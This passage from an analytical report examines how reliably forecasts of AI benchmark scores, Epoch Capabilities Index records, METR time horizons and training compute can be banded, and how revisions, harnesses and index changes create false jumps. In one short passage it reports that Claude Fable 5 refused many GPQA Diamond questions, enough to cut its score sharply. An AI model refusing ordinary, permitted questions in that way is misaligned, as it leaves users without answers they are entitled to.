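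If any two of $n$ curves have errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is only as informative as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent curves. With 20 curves and a correlation of only 0.15, that is about five. As a rough guide to the effect on the band, five independent curves in the earlier example would give a 95% band from 2% to 99%. Adding more benchmarks from the same years would hardly help, because however large $n$ becomes, the formula never exceeds $1/\rho$, which here is 6.7.

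### Three steep rises

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of exceptionally hard mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist days. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed scores of 35.4% for GPT-5.5 and 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro, a version for harder questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, a rise of 4.3 log-odds units over GPT-5.5 in about five months.

However, the problems had changed in between. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 on 12 June, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Of the remaining 43, 2 are public, so Astra's score means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.5, which had scored 35.4% in April, scored 72.5% on the revised set. So about 1.6 of the 4.3 units are the difference between two tests of the same model, and the other 2.7 came from better models.

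The revision cannot easily explain all of those 1.6 units. GPT-5.5 had solved 17 of the 48 private problems in the old set. If it kept all 17 and also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have 29 of 41, or 71%. Luck or different settings probably also contributed. Luck matters on a test this small. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, two runs of GPT-5 Pro each solved six problems, but not the same six.

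On the revised set, the climb looks fast but fairly even. GPT-5.5 came out in April, Claude Fable 5 (87.8%) in June, and Astra in September. The step from GPT-5.5 to Claude Fable 5 is 1.0 unit, and the step from Claude Fable 5 to Astra is 1.7 units. The second step has a standard error of more than 1 unit because Astra missed only one problem.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The benchmark compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need, so a score is not simply the share of games solved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages its memory, and 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's own memory features. OpenAI's announcement lists the 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from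 the standard harness. That comparison gives a gain of 9.4 units, whereas using the standard harness for both models gives 3.0. A gain of 3.0 units in two months is still very large, and ARC Prize calls it a step change.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. The best score therefore rose by 3.3 units on the logit scale in thirteen months. If Astra's score is dated to its release in September, about 2.3 of those units came in the first eleven months and 1.0 in the last two.

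Scores on other benchmarks changed much less over the same months. The last three rows of the table show the best scores from OpenAI's April and September announcements. All dates are in 2026 unless stated otherwise.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November) | 3.3 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% (July) | 62.7% (September) | 3.0 |
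| FrontierMath Tier 4, revised set | 72.5% (model from April) | 97.6% (September) | 2.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 85.0% (April) | 95.0% (September) | 1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.4% (April) | 96.0% (September) | 0.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.7% (April) | 65.0% (September) | 0.3 |

GPQA Diamond was already close to its maximum, but Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions, still had plenty of room to rise. Benchmarks that share a frontier can therefore rise by very different amounts, and the forecaster has to predict those differences too. The shared frontier also makes their errors correlated, so the forecaster has fewer independent curves than benchmarks.

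### One model, two scores

A false jump occurs when the score changes but the model doesn't. The clearest evidence comes from pairs of scores for a single model.

| Model and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score | What differed | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% | Revised problems, perhaps settings | 1.6 |
| o3-mini, FrontierMath | 11% | 32% | Harness, tools and problem selection | 1.3 |
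| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | Two memory settings | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | 99.9% | Standard harness or OpenAI adapter | 6.4 |
| Claude Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 55.6% | 93.2% | Treatment of refusals | 2.4 |

The first kind of false jump comes from faulty problems. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI had estimated that 7% of the original FrontierMath problems contained errors, and used 10% to be cautious. The June revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. With 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems faulty, even a perfect mathematician might have scored only about 60% on the old version of that tier. A forecaster who assumed a ceiling near 90% would have mistaken the leveling off of scores near 60% for a slowdown in ability, and the rise after the revision for a sudden acceleration.

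Changes also occurred within the old version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token budget (the amount of text a model may process) in November 2025 and fixes to two problems in January 2026. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the record rose from 19% to 31%, but the new record came from a manual run on the ChatGPT website after the usual software timed out.

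A benchmark score can depend as much on the harness as on the problems. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record got long, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old moves instead of dropping them, raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that its settings match how people use the model. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and now publishes both results. A forecast could use scores from either harness, but not a series that switches between them.

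Astra's results show that the choice of harness affects the shape of the curve as well as its height. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting. The adjustment from one harness to the other therefore differs by setting and, judging by GPT-5.6 Sol, by model.

Tool access can make a hard problem easier. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says that OpenAI reported a score of over 32% for o3-mini with a Python tool, while Epoch AI got 11% using its own software. The two tests also used different selections of problems, so the tool alone can't explain the gap.

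Refusals can make a model's score fall even when its capability has not. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the evaluation company Vals AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 93.2% on GPQA Diamond when another Claude model answered the questions it refused, and at 55.6% when refusals counted as wrong. Counting refusals as wrong would have moved it from second place to 94th.

Smaller differences occur even within one company's tables. OpenAI reported a score of 71.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the security benchmark SEC-Bench Pro in July and 79.1% in September. That gap, 0.4 log-odds units, is about as large as the gain on GPQA Diamond between April and September.

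### How many models it takes to link two versions

When a benchmark is revised, a forecaster could continue the series by testing the same models on both versions. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines how well the public record supports this, using evidence up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions.

Costa fits a straight line from old scores to new ones on a suitable scale. A slope of 1 means the new version shifts every score by the same amount, so a forecaster can just move the old series up or down. For seven systems on the two versions of METR's time horizon, the slope was 1.21 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Joining the series without this correction would make progress look faster after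 the switch.

For six systems tested on both MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 in log-odds, 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 on a logarithmic scale. This mildly supports using log-odds, though the log-odds interval, 0.79 to 1.16, is wide enough to include a considerable change of slope. MMLU-Pro also tests somewhat different abilities, so Costa treats the comparison as a stress test.

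Links with so few systems can reliably detect only slopes that differ from 1 by at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 shared systems, if noise and spread stayed the same. For FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.5 is the only model with a score on both versions in OpenAI's April and July tables, which is enough to estimate the shift but not the slope. Epoch AI avoids the problem by treating the old and revised sets as separate benchmarks in its index. This is also the right choice for a library of past curves, although it makes each curve shorter.

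The audit also found that 52 of 71 substantive quantitative results (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the whole collection was equivalent to 1.85 equally represented sources. These figures describe Costa's hand-picked sample, not all AI evaluation. Repeated measurements with the same tasks and software can share an error, and a forecaster who treats them as independent will make the band too narrow. Costa concludes that forecasters should include changes of instrument in their uncertainty and test their intervals across such changes.

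*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* goes further and advises against extending trend lines on most benchmarks, because their scores have no natural unit. This is a serious objection to calling Astra's 2.7 units on FrontierMath "twice as much progress" as another model's 1.35. A forecast of the next published score can do without a natural unit if the curves behave regularly. Pooling benchmarks, however, requires a unit of log-odds to mean roughly the same thing on each of them. The gains in the earlier table ranged from 0.3 to 2.7 units over about five months, which casts doubt on that.

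### Where a band from past curves would be usable

The best case is a forecast three to six months ahead on a benchmark with hundreds of questions, a fixed problem set and harness, and a score between about 20% and 80%. Even then the band will be wide. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicts missing scores for models that already exist, which makes its task easier in the most important respect. With 20 scores known, its 80% intervals were 23 points wide, and 95% intervals would be about 35 points wide if the errors were normal. Intervals for future scores should probably be wider. The smallest and largest of the gains between April and September would raise a score of 50% to 57% and 94%, respectively.

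When a benchmark score is above 90%, the band is narrow in percentage points and likely to hold as long as the test stays the same. From 96%, a change of one log-odds unit moves the score only down to 90% or up to 98.5%. Such a forecast is safe but gives very little information about AI progress.

For a benchmark still near its floor, a one-year band from past curves would cover most of the scale. ARC-AGI-3 and the Remote Labor Index both left the floor quickly, but other hard benchmarks may stay there for years, and a library of finished curves underrepresents those. A more sensible forecast is the probability that the score will pass some level, such as 50%, within a year. Beyond a year, past curves can probably support only a rough forecast of when the benchmark will saturate, which has usually taken one to three years.

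Anyone building such bands should test them by choosing a past cutoff date, hiding every later score on every benchmark, and forecasting the hidden scores together. Leaving out one benchmark at a time and predicting it from the rest lets information about later models leak into the forecast. If shared jumps were as frequent as in the earlier jump example and pushed every score above its band, one-year coverage would again be 74%. Nearly all the misses would fall in the same years, so ten benchmarks that stayed inside their bands through one year without a jump would be little more evidence for the bands than one benchmark that did.

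## The record of composite indices and time horizons

Composite indices and time horizons have no ceiling at 100%, and each gives one curve for the whole frontier, so they are better suited than single benchmarks to testing smooth forecasts. The ECI table is now long enough for several such tests from past cut points.

### The arrival of reasoning models

By the end of June 2024, five models had set an ECI record on release, from GPT-4 (126.19, March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.00, June 2024). A least-squares line through Epoch AI's scores for these models rises by 2.3 points a year. It predicts a score of 129.8 for 17 December 2024, with a 95% band from 124.4 to 135.3. OpenAI released o1 that day, and it scored 142.67, 7.5 standard errors above the forecast. The smaller o1-mini had already scored above the band in September, with 136.64 against an upper limit of 134.1.

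The forecast would still have missed under a rougher assumption or with newer data. A random walk with drift, fitted to the same five scores, gives a band from 123.3 to 139.6. Two more non-reasoning models set records for their kind in September and October 2024, and a line fitted to all seven scores gives a band from 126.4 to 138.7. Epoch AI's own line for non-reasoning models uses records up to February 2025, and the upper limit of its 90% band for mid-December 2024 is still 139.2.

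The slope is fitted to only five points, four of them from a four-month span of 2024, so it depends heavily on GPT-4, whose own score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. But o1 scored at least three points above the top of every band, so for a forecaster in 2024, reasoning models were a break from the trend under any of the usual assumptions.

### Eight shapes for one record

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curve shapes on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and one from the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML V2. The simplest shape was a single straight line. Another was a pair of unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, which allows both a jump and a change of slope. The rest were a line with at most one bend at a date chosen from the data, a curve whose slope grows logarithmically,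 a quadratic, a power law, an exponential, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

Epoch AI tested them with an expanding window:

1. Fit each curve to the data up to an early cut point, which for the ECI was June 2024.
2. Predict all the later scores and compute the typical error for those within six months of the cut point.
3. Move the cut point forward by one observation and start again.

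The two unconnected lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models brought a one-off rise, after which progress was roughly two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI does not commit to a precise growth rate. To test the ranking, it dropped observations one at a time and kept every curve that beat the leader in at least 5% of these trials. It also repeated the comparison with the best score interpolated day by day, because a company that releases models more often can otherwise seem to be progressing faster.

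The exception was WeirdML V2, which a single straight line fitted best. It allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not aimed at that setting. The data also include only about a year of models from before the break, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well.

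The winning shape benefits from hindsight. Epoch AI knew in 2026 that reasoning models were the right place to split the data, but in June 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit a second line to. The comparison is therefore good evidence about what happened, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted it. It also scores only central forecasts, not bands.

### The record of November 2026

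This report's opening forecast used a line through the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026. Its 95% band for 9 November was 164.8 to 171.0, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Applying other assumptions to the same table leads to different conclusions about that score.

| Assumption | Central forecast | 95% band | Chance of 174 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, all 13 records | 167.9 | 164.8–171.0 | under 0.1% |
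| Straight line, last six records | 170.3 | 166.2–174.3 | 3% |
| Quadratic, all 13 records | 169.6 | 164.8–174.4 | 3% |
| Random walk with drift | 168.7 | 161.4–176.0 | 7% |

The November record is a break under the first assumption but an ordinary good year under the last. The central forecasts differ by less than 2.5 points, so nearly all of the difference between the forecasts is in the width of the band. The probability density near a score of 174 was almost fifty times as high under the random walk as under the line through all 13 records.

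Even a careful forecaster could have missed this in June, because the record up to then somewhat favoured the straight line. When a random walk drifts away from a fitted line, it tends to stay on the same side for a while, but here the correlation between one miss and the next was only 0.02. The quadratic's bend was about one standard error from zero, which nobody would normally report. Yet allowing for that bend raises the top of the band by 3.4 points. Thirteen scores can't show whether the trend is bending, and a forecast five months ahead is sensitive to whether it is.

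The errors of earlier forecasts would have given some warning. The next table repeats the straight-line forecast from earlier cut points, each time for the record that came closest to five months after the cut.

| Cut point | Record forecast | 95% band | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 147.8–161.3 | 153.1 | −1.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 150.6–159.7 | 155.1 | 0.0 |
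| October 2025 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 152.0–161.5 | 158.6 | +1.8 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 154.5–162.4 | 161.7 | +3.2 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 155.5–162.5 | 161.7 | +2.7 |
| February 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 157.6–163.8 | 162.5 | +1.8 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 164.8–171.0 | 174 | +6.1 |

The first six outcomes all fell inside the band. Over those six, the band narrowed by more than half because each new score made the estimate of the line more precise, while the errors moved from slightly negative to clearly positive. Someone who checked only whether each outcome fell inside the band would have become more confident with every row.

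Counting only forecasts that do not overlap leaves four: June to December 2024, June to November 2025, November 2025 to April 2026, and June to November 2026. The line missed the first and the last. A true 95% band would miss two or more out of four only 1.4% of the time. That figure overstates the case against the line, because both misses are famous surprises that anyone choosing test dates today would pick. Still, the random walk missed only in December 2024.

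The best score to date behaved quite differently from the scores of new record-setters. Claude Fable 5 kept the record all summer. By 31 August, its score of 162.48 was just above the bottom of the line's band for that day (162.2), and a forecaster tracking the best available model might have begun to suspect a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra then scored 169 in September, while the top of the band rose from 168.2 to 169.4 over the month. Ten weeks after 31 August, the record was three points above the top of the band.

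### Whether the scale moved

A change in how the index is computed could also produce a false jump here, and the timing looks suspicious. Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method on 4 November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*, five days before Claude Fable 5.2 came out. The forecasts above use scores from 1 September, computed with the old method, while the 174 was computed with the new one.

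The switch seems too small to explain the miss. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, with no notable change for any frontier model. If the new record were one point lower, it would still be two points above the line's band. A single model's score could have moved by more than the average, but the switch would have to have raised the new record by about three points to explain the miss.

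Epoch AI's own 90% band, interpolated to the release date, ends at about 173.9. The published score of 174 is rounded, so the unrounded score could be inside or outside the band. The comparison at the start of the report used the band's limit for 12 November, 174.05, which put the record just inside. Bogaart and colleagues fairly describe the score as above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted, and as "just one data point". By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had joined Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, which makes it less likely that the high score was a quirk of one company's model.

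Routine revisions of old scores also matter. An older version of the table, which Epoch AI published with its estimate of a 90% speed-up in April 2024, includes eight of the 13 reasoning records. By September 2026, the scores of these eight, excluding GPT-5, which anchors the scale, had moved by half a point on average, and o3-pro's had moved by 1.2 points. Such revisions can change which model held the record. The older table put GPT-5.2 two points behind Gemini 3 Pro, and the newer one puts it slightly ahead. The backtests above therefore make the line look slightly more accurate than it would have been in 2025, when a forecaster would have had only the scores of that time.

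The Bayesian method makes it easier for Epoch AI to give the probability that one model is better than another, such as 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. But the method has to replace scores of 100% with slightly lower ones, and Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of replacement affects the index. The strongest models have the most scores of 100%, so the effect is presumably largest for the models that set records.

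### One high score and a slope ratio

Seven months earlier, Anthropic had faced a similar question about a single model. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it publicly. Anthropic tracks its own models on an internal version of the ECI, partly based on private benchmarks. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the internal and public scales are not directly comparable because few results link them. Anthropic's models had long followed a straight line on the internal scale, and Mythos Preview was well above it.

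To test for acceleration, Anthropic fitted two lines that meet at an earlier model and divided the later slope by the earlier one. When the lines meet at Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025), the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. When they meet at Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026), it rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28.

The gap between the two ratios comes mostly from arithmetic. Suppose a trend rises by 15.6 points a year and one new model lands 6 points above it. If the analyst dates the break four months before that model, the extra 6 points add 18 points a year to the later slope, and the ratio is about 2.2. If the break is two months before, the ratio is 3.3, and if it is one month before, the ratio is 5.6. Because a jump has no slope, an analyst who describes it with a slope ratio can get any number above one by moving the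 breakpoint.

Anthropic said it did not know whether the change would continue. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it and so gave little information about its ability. Nine days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend line. It scored 155.93 on Epoch AI's public scale, less than a point above Opus 4.6.

Opus 4.7 was a poor test of whether the frontier inside the company had moved for good. Mythos Preview was reportedly a larger model, so the next Opus could fall on the old line even if the frontier had moved. The forecaster needed more points from the same series, which outsiders did not have.

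### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some of those points became available in November, at least indirectly. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including benchmark scores of unreleased models, details of training compute and interviews with staff. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

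The main published result is METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports this estimate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors.) The published measure behind the estimate is Anthropic's internal index.

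Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Any forecast for 2027 depends on whether there was a jump or a change in slope, and most forecasters cannot see the internal scores needed to decide.

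Public data from all companies together give a weaker version of the same result. A line fitted to the seven ECI records from September 2024 to October 2025 rises by 12.7 points a year. A line fitted to the six from November 2025 to June 2026 rises by 17.4, or 1.4 times as fast. The difference is a little over two standard errors, which is suggestive at best because the split was chosen after reading METR's dates. The record then rose by 11.5 points in the five months from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2, a pace of 27.5 a year, but a pace measured between two records could easily be a fluke.

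The cause of faster progress matters because some causes run out. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the assessment as saying that the pace may first have picked up for a mixture of reasons, but that AI automation of research is probably the large majority of the reason it is still high. The grounds for this are redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

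She uses a short calculation to check whether the claim is plausible. Ability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones are used up, so the required speed-up may now be about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

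The conversion from work to progress is the weakest step. In April, staff had reported a speed-up of about four times from Mythos Preview, and Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times that. By that estimate, a twelvefold speed-up would be far too small. Either the April estimate was too pessimistic or something besides automation accounts for much of the progress. The published evidence does not settle which, though METR saw material it could not publish.

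For a prediction band, the interval matters more than the central estimate. If the old pace on Anthropic's index was about 15.5 points a year, a speed-up by a factor of 1.3 to 3 means a gain of 20 to 47 points over the next year. That is a spread of 26 points before adding the scatter of individual models, and it assumes that the new pace stays constant, whereas Cotra expects it to compound. If better models speed up progress further, uncertainty about today's ability makes the future pace uncertain too, and a band with a fixed covariance function around a straight line is the wrong model.

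### How fast the time horizon doubles

Growth in METR's time horizon has similarly accelerated. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. That August, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI found that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* (2026) described growth of about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

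Those rates lead to very different forecasts. The table extends each trend to the end of 2026, starting from METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long run (Greenblatt) | 210 days | 3.3 times | 20 hours |
| 2024 (Greenblatt) | 185 days | 3.9 times | 24 hours |
| 2025 (Greenblatt) | 135 days | 6.5 times | 42 hours |
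| Since 2023 (METR) | 131 days | 6.9 times | 45 hours |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 110 days | 10 times | 67 hours |

The longest forecast is more than three times the shortest. A band around any one of these trends would show how widely models scatter around it, but not the effect of the choice of period, which matters more.

The ECI supports the values in the middle of the table. Its growth of 14.2 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 129 days, using the rough conversion of five points per doubling from the index's launch. This is only mild support, because the two measures follow mostly the same models.

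*METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast pace to the growing share of compute that companies spend on reinforcement learning. It expects progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is already large, because the share can't keep rising forever. If that is right, the recent slope reflects a temporary shift, and the long-run slope is the better guide beyond a year or so. But METR's assessment suggests that something else has since kept the pace fast, at least at one company.

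### Why the intervals widen

METR's time horizon estimates became less certain as models improved. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spans a little over two doublings, while the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon is about 12 hours, spans 3.6. At one doubling every 131 days, 3.6 doublings are about 16 months of progress. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 on the ECI corresponds to less than six months of progress.

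The reason is that METR has to estimate the 50% point from the tasks it has. Suppose its longest tasks take people 16 hours, there are ten of them, and the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles. Based on these ten tasks alone, a model that solves five has an estimated horizon of 16 hours, and one more success raises the estimate to 26 hours. For a model that solves eight, the estimate is 79 hours, and one more success raises it to 203. If a model solves all ten, the results put no upper limit on its horizon.

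Those long horizons are extrapolations, so they also depend on how steeply success falls with task length. If the log-odds of success fell by 0.8 per doubling instead of 0.6, eight successes would imply a horizon of 53 hours rather than 79. When a model's horizon is in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths, both shorter and longer tasks constrain the estimate, so the slope hardly matters.

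This also explains why the intervals are lopsided. The lower limit for Opus 4.6 is a bit less than half the estimate, while the upper limit is more than five times as large as the estimate. Failures on tasks of moderate length would show that a model is weak, but there are too few very long tasks to show how strong it is. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. METR had no valid measurement of human time for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

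A forecaster who fits a trend to the horizons should therefore weight the early points more heavily than the late ones. This is statistically correct, but the late points are the ones that would reveal a change of pace. If the doubling time had halved in 2026, the change would take a while to detect from the horizons.

### A flat stretch in the scale

The unit of the time horizon raises a further difficulty. METR's fit assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption. With $p_j(t)$ for the chance that AI $j$ solves a task that takes people a time $t$, their simpler model is

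$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)} = \alpha_j - \beta\,f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of the AI, $\beta$ is a common slope, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR's method amounts to a straight line for $f$. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated $f$ from METR's data, allowing any smooth curve that never falls and using the same curve for all 26 AIs. A second model also gives each task its own difficulty, even among tasks of equal length.

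The estimated $f$ is close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for an AI than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. The new estimates predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's did, and the two sets of estimates differ most for AIs with horizons in the flat range.

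Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. Their fit does not use release dates, so the trend over time comes from the data. But their result changes what the trend means. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, and at a doubling every 210 days, reaching 30 minutes takes about 20 months. For most of 2023 and 2024, the frontier was therefore probably in a range where a small gain in ability produced a large gain in minutes. If so, ability grew more slowly in those years than the horizons suggest, and its growth has sped up more since then than the doubling times indicate.

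The flat stretch also affects bands, because a small error in ability becomes a large error in time wherever $f$ is flat. Horizons between 2 and 30 minutes are therefore noisy. A forecaster could allow for this in the same way as for a scoring rule, by forecasting $\alpha_j$ and converting the edges of the band into hours at the end. But nobody has estimated $f$ beyond the longest tasks. It might be flat or steep there, and any forecast of horizons of several weeks has to assume a shape for it.

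### Forecasts made by people

People can use information that no curve contains, such as plans for larger training runs, but their forecasts have missed in both directions. Greenblatt had seen reasonably good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over 2 hours. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, as he had expected, but there was no very large jump. A year later his forecast was too low. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which is below METR's entire interval.

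Cotra's forecast is the easiest to compare with a statistical band, because she published percentiles. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. The long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but she set her median higher because recent progress might have been faster. By early March Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

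Her central forecast was close to the 2024 trend in the table, so the choice of period accounts for much of the error. The width of her forecast was more reasonable than her own verdict suggests. If her percentiles come from a lognormal distribution, the 95% band runs from about 8 to 75 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February, a doubling every 131 days would give 68 hours by the end of December, which is far above her 80th percentile but still inside that band.

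It may never be possible to score her forecast properly. Applying the same growth to both ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 gives a range of 30 to 376 hours, all above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurements.

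## Long records of training compute and other technologies

The ECI record starts in 2023, but estimates of training compute go back to 1952, far enough to include a large slope change and a jump. Dozens of cost histories exist for other technologies, and researchers have used them to test bands thousands of times.

### Seventy years of training compute

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the compute used in the final training runs of 123 milestone systems. The first three rows of the table give their results, with 95% intervals. The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which gives a 90% interval of growth by a factor of four to six per year.

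| Period | Models | Doubling time in months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 21.3 (17.0–29.3) | 1.5 times |
| 2010–2022 | Ordinary | 5.7 (4.3–9.0) | 4.3 times |
| Late 2015–2022 | Unusually large | 9.9 (7.7–17.1) | 2.3 times |
| 2020–2026 | Frontier language models | 5.2 (4.6–6.0) | 5 times |

The slope of the training compute trend changed around 2010, when deep learning took off. Sevilla and colleagues saw no sudden rise in level then, and their results barely differ if the new era starts in 2012 instead. In late 2015 the level did jump, but only for the largest models. Starting with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, a few companies trained systems with 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the trend predicted, while compute for ordinary models kept growing at its old rate.

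Sevilla and colleagues picked out the group of large models by eye, then chose a threshold that reproduced their choice. They say they aren't confident in the distinction. But the models that set compute records also show a break around September 2015.

### Whether earlier bands would have held

A forecaster in 2010 would have badly misjudged the pace, because all later doubling times fell outside the interval for the old one, 17 to 29 months. A band for individual models would have held for longer, but only because it was too wide to be of much use. If the 19 early models were spread evenly over the period, the reported fit implies that a typical model missed the trend by a factor of about 35. A 95% band for a new model would then have extended a factor of about 5,000 above and below the trend. Ordinary models rose relative to the old trend by a factor of three a year, so they would have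 reached the top of the band only around 2017. By 2022 they would have been about a hundred times above the top of the band.

The same rough calculation for 2010 to 2016 gives a band that reaches about $9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP at the start of 2016. The line through the large models starts at $4 \times 10^{21}$, so the largest models would have been above the band almost at once. Ordinary models would have stayed within it, since their doubling time was 5.3 months before 2016 and 5.9 months after.

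Forecasters who then fitted one line to both groups made a further error. In 2018 Amodei and Hernandez found from 15 systems that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Sevilla and colleagues attribute much of that pace to mixing the two groups, which turns a jump into a steeper slope. At 3.4 months per doubling, the compute used in the largest run should have grown more than 500-fold between AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020, but GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

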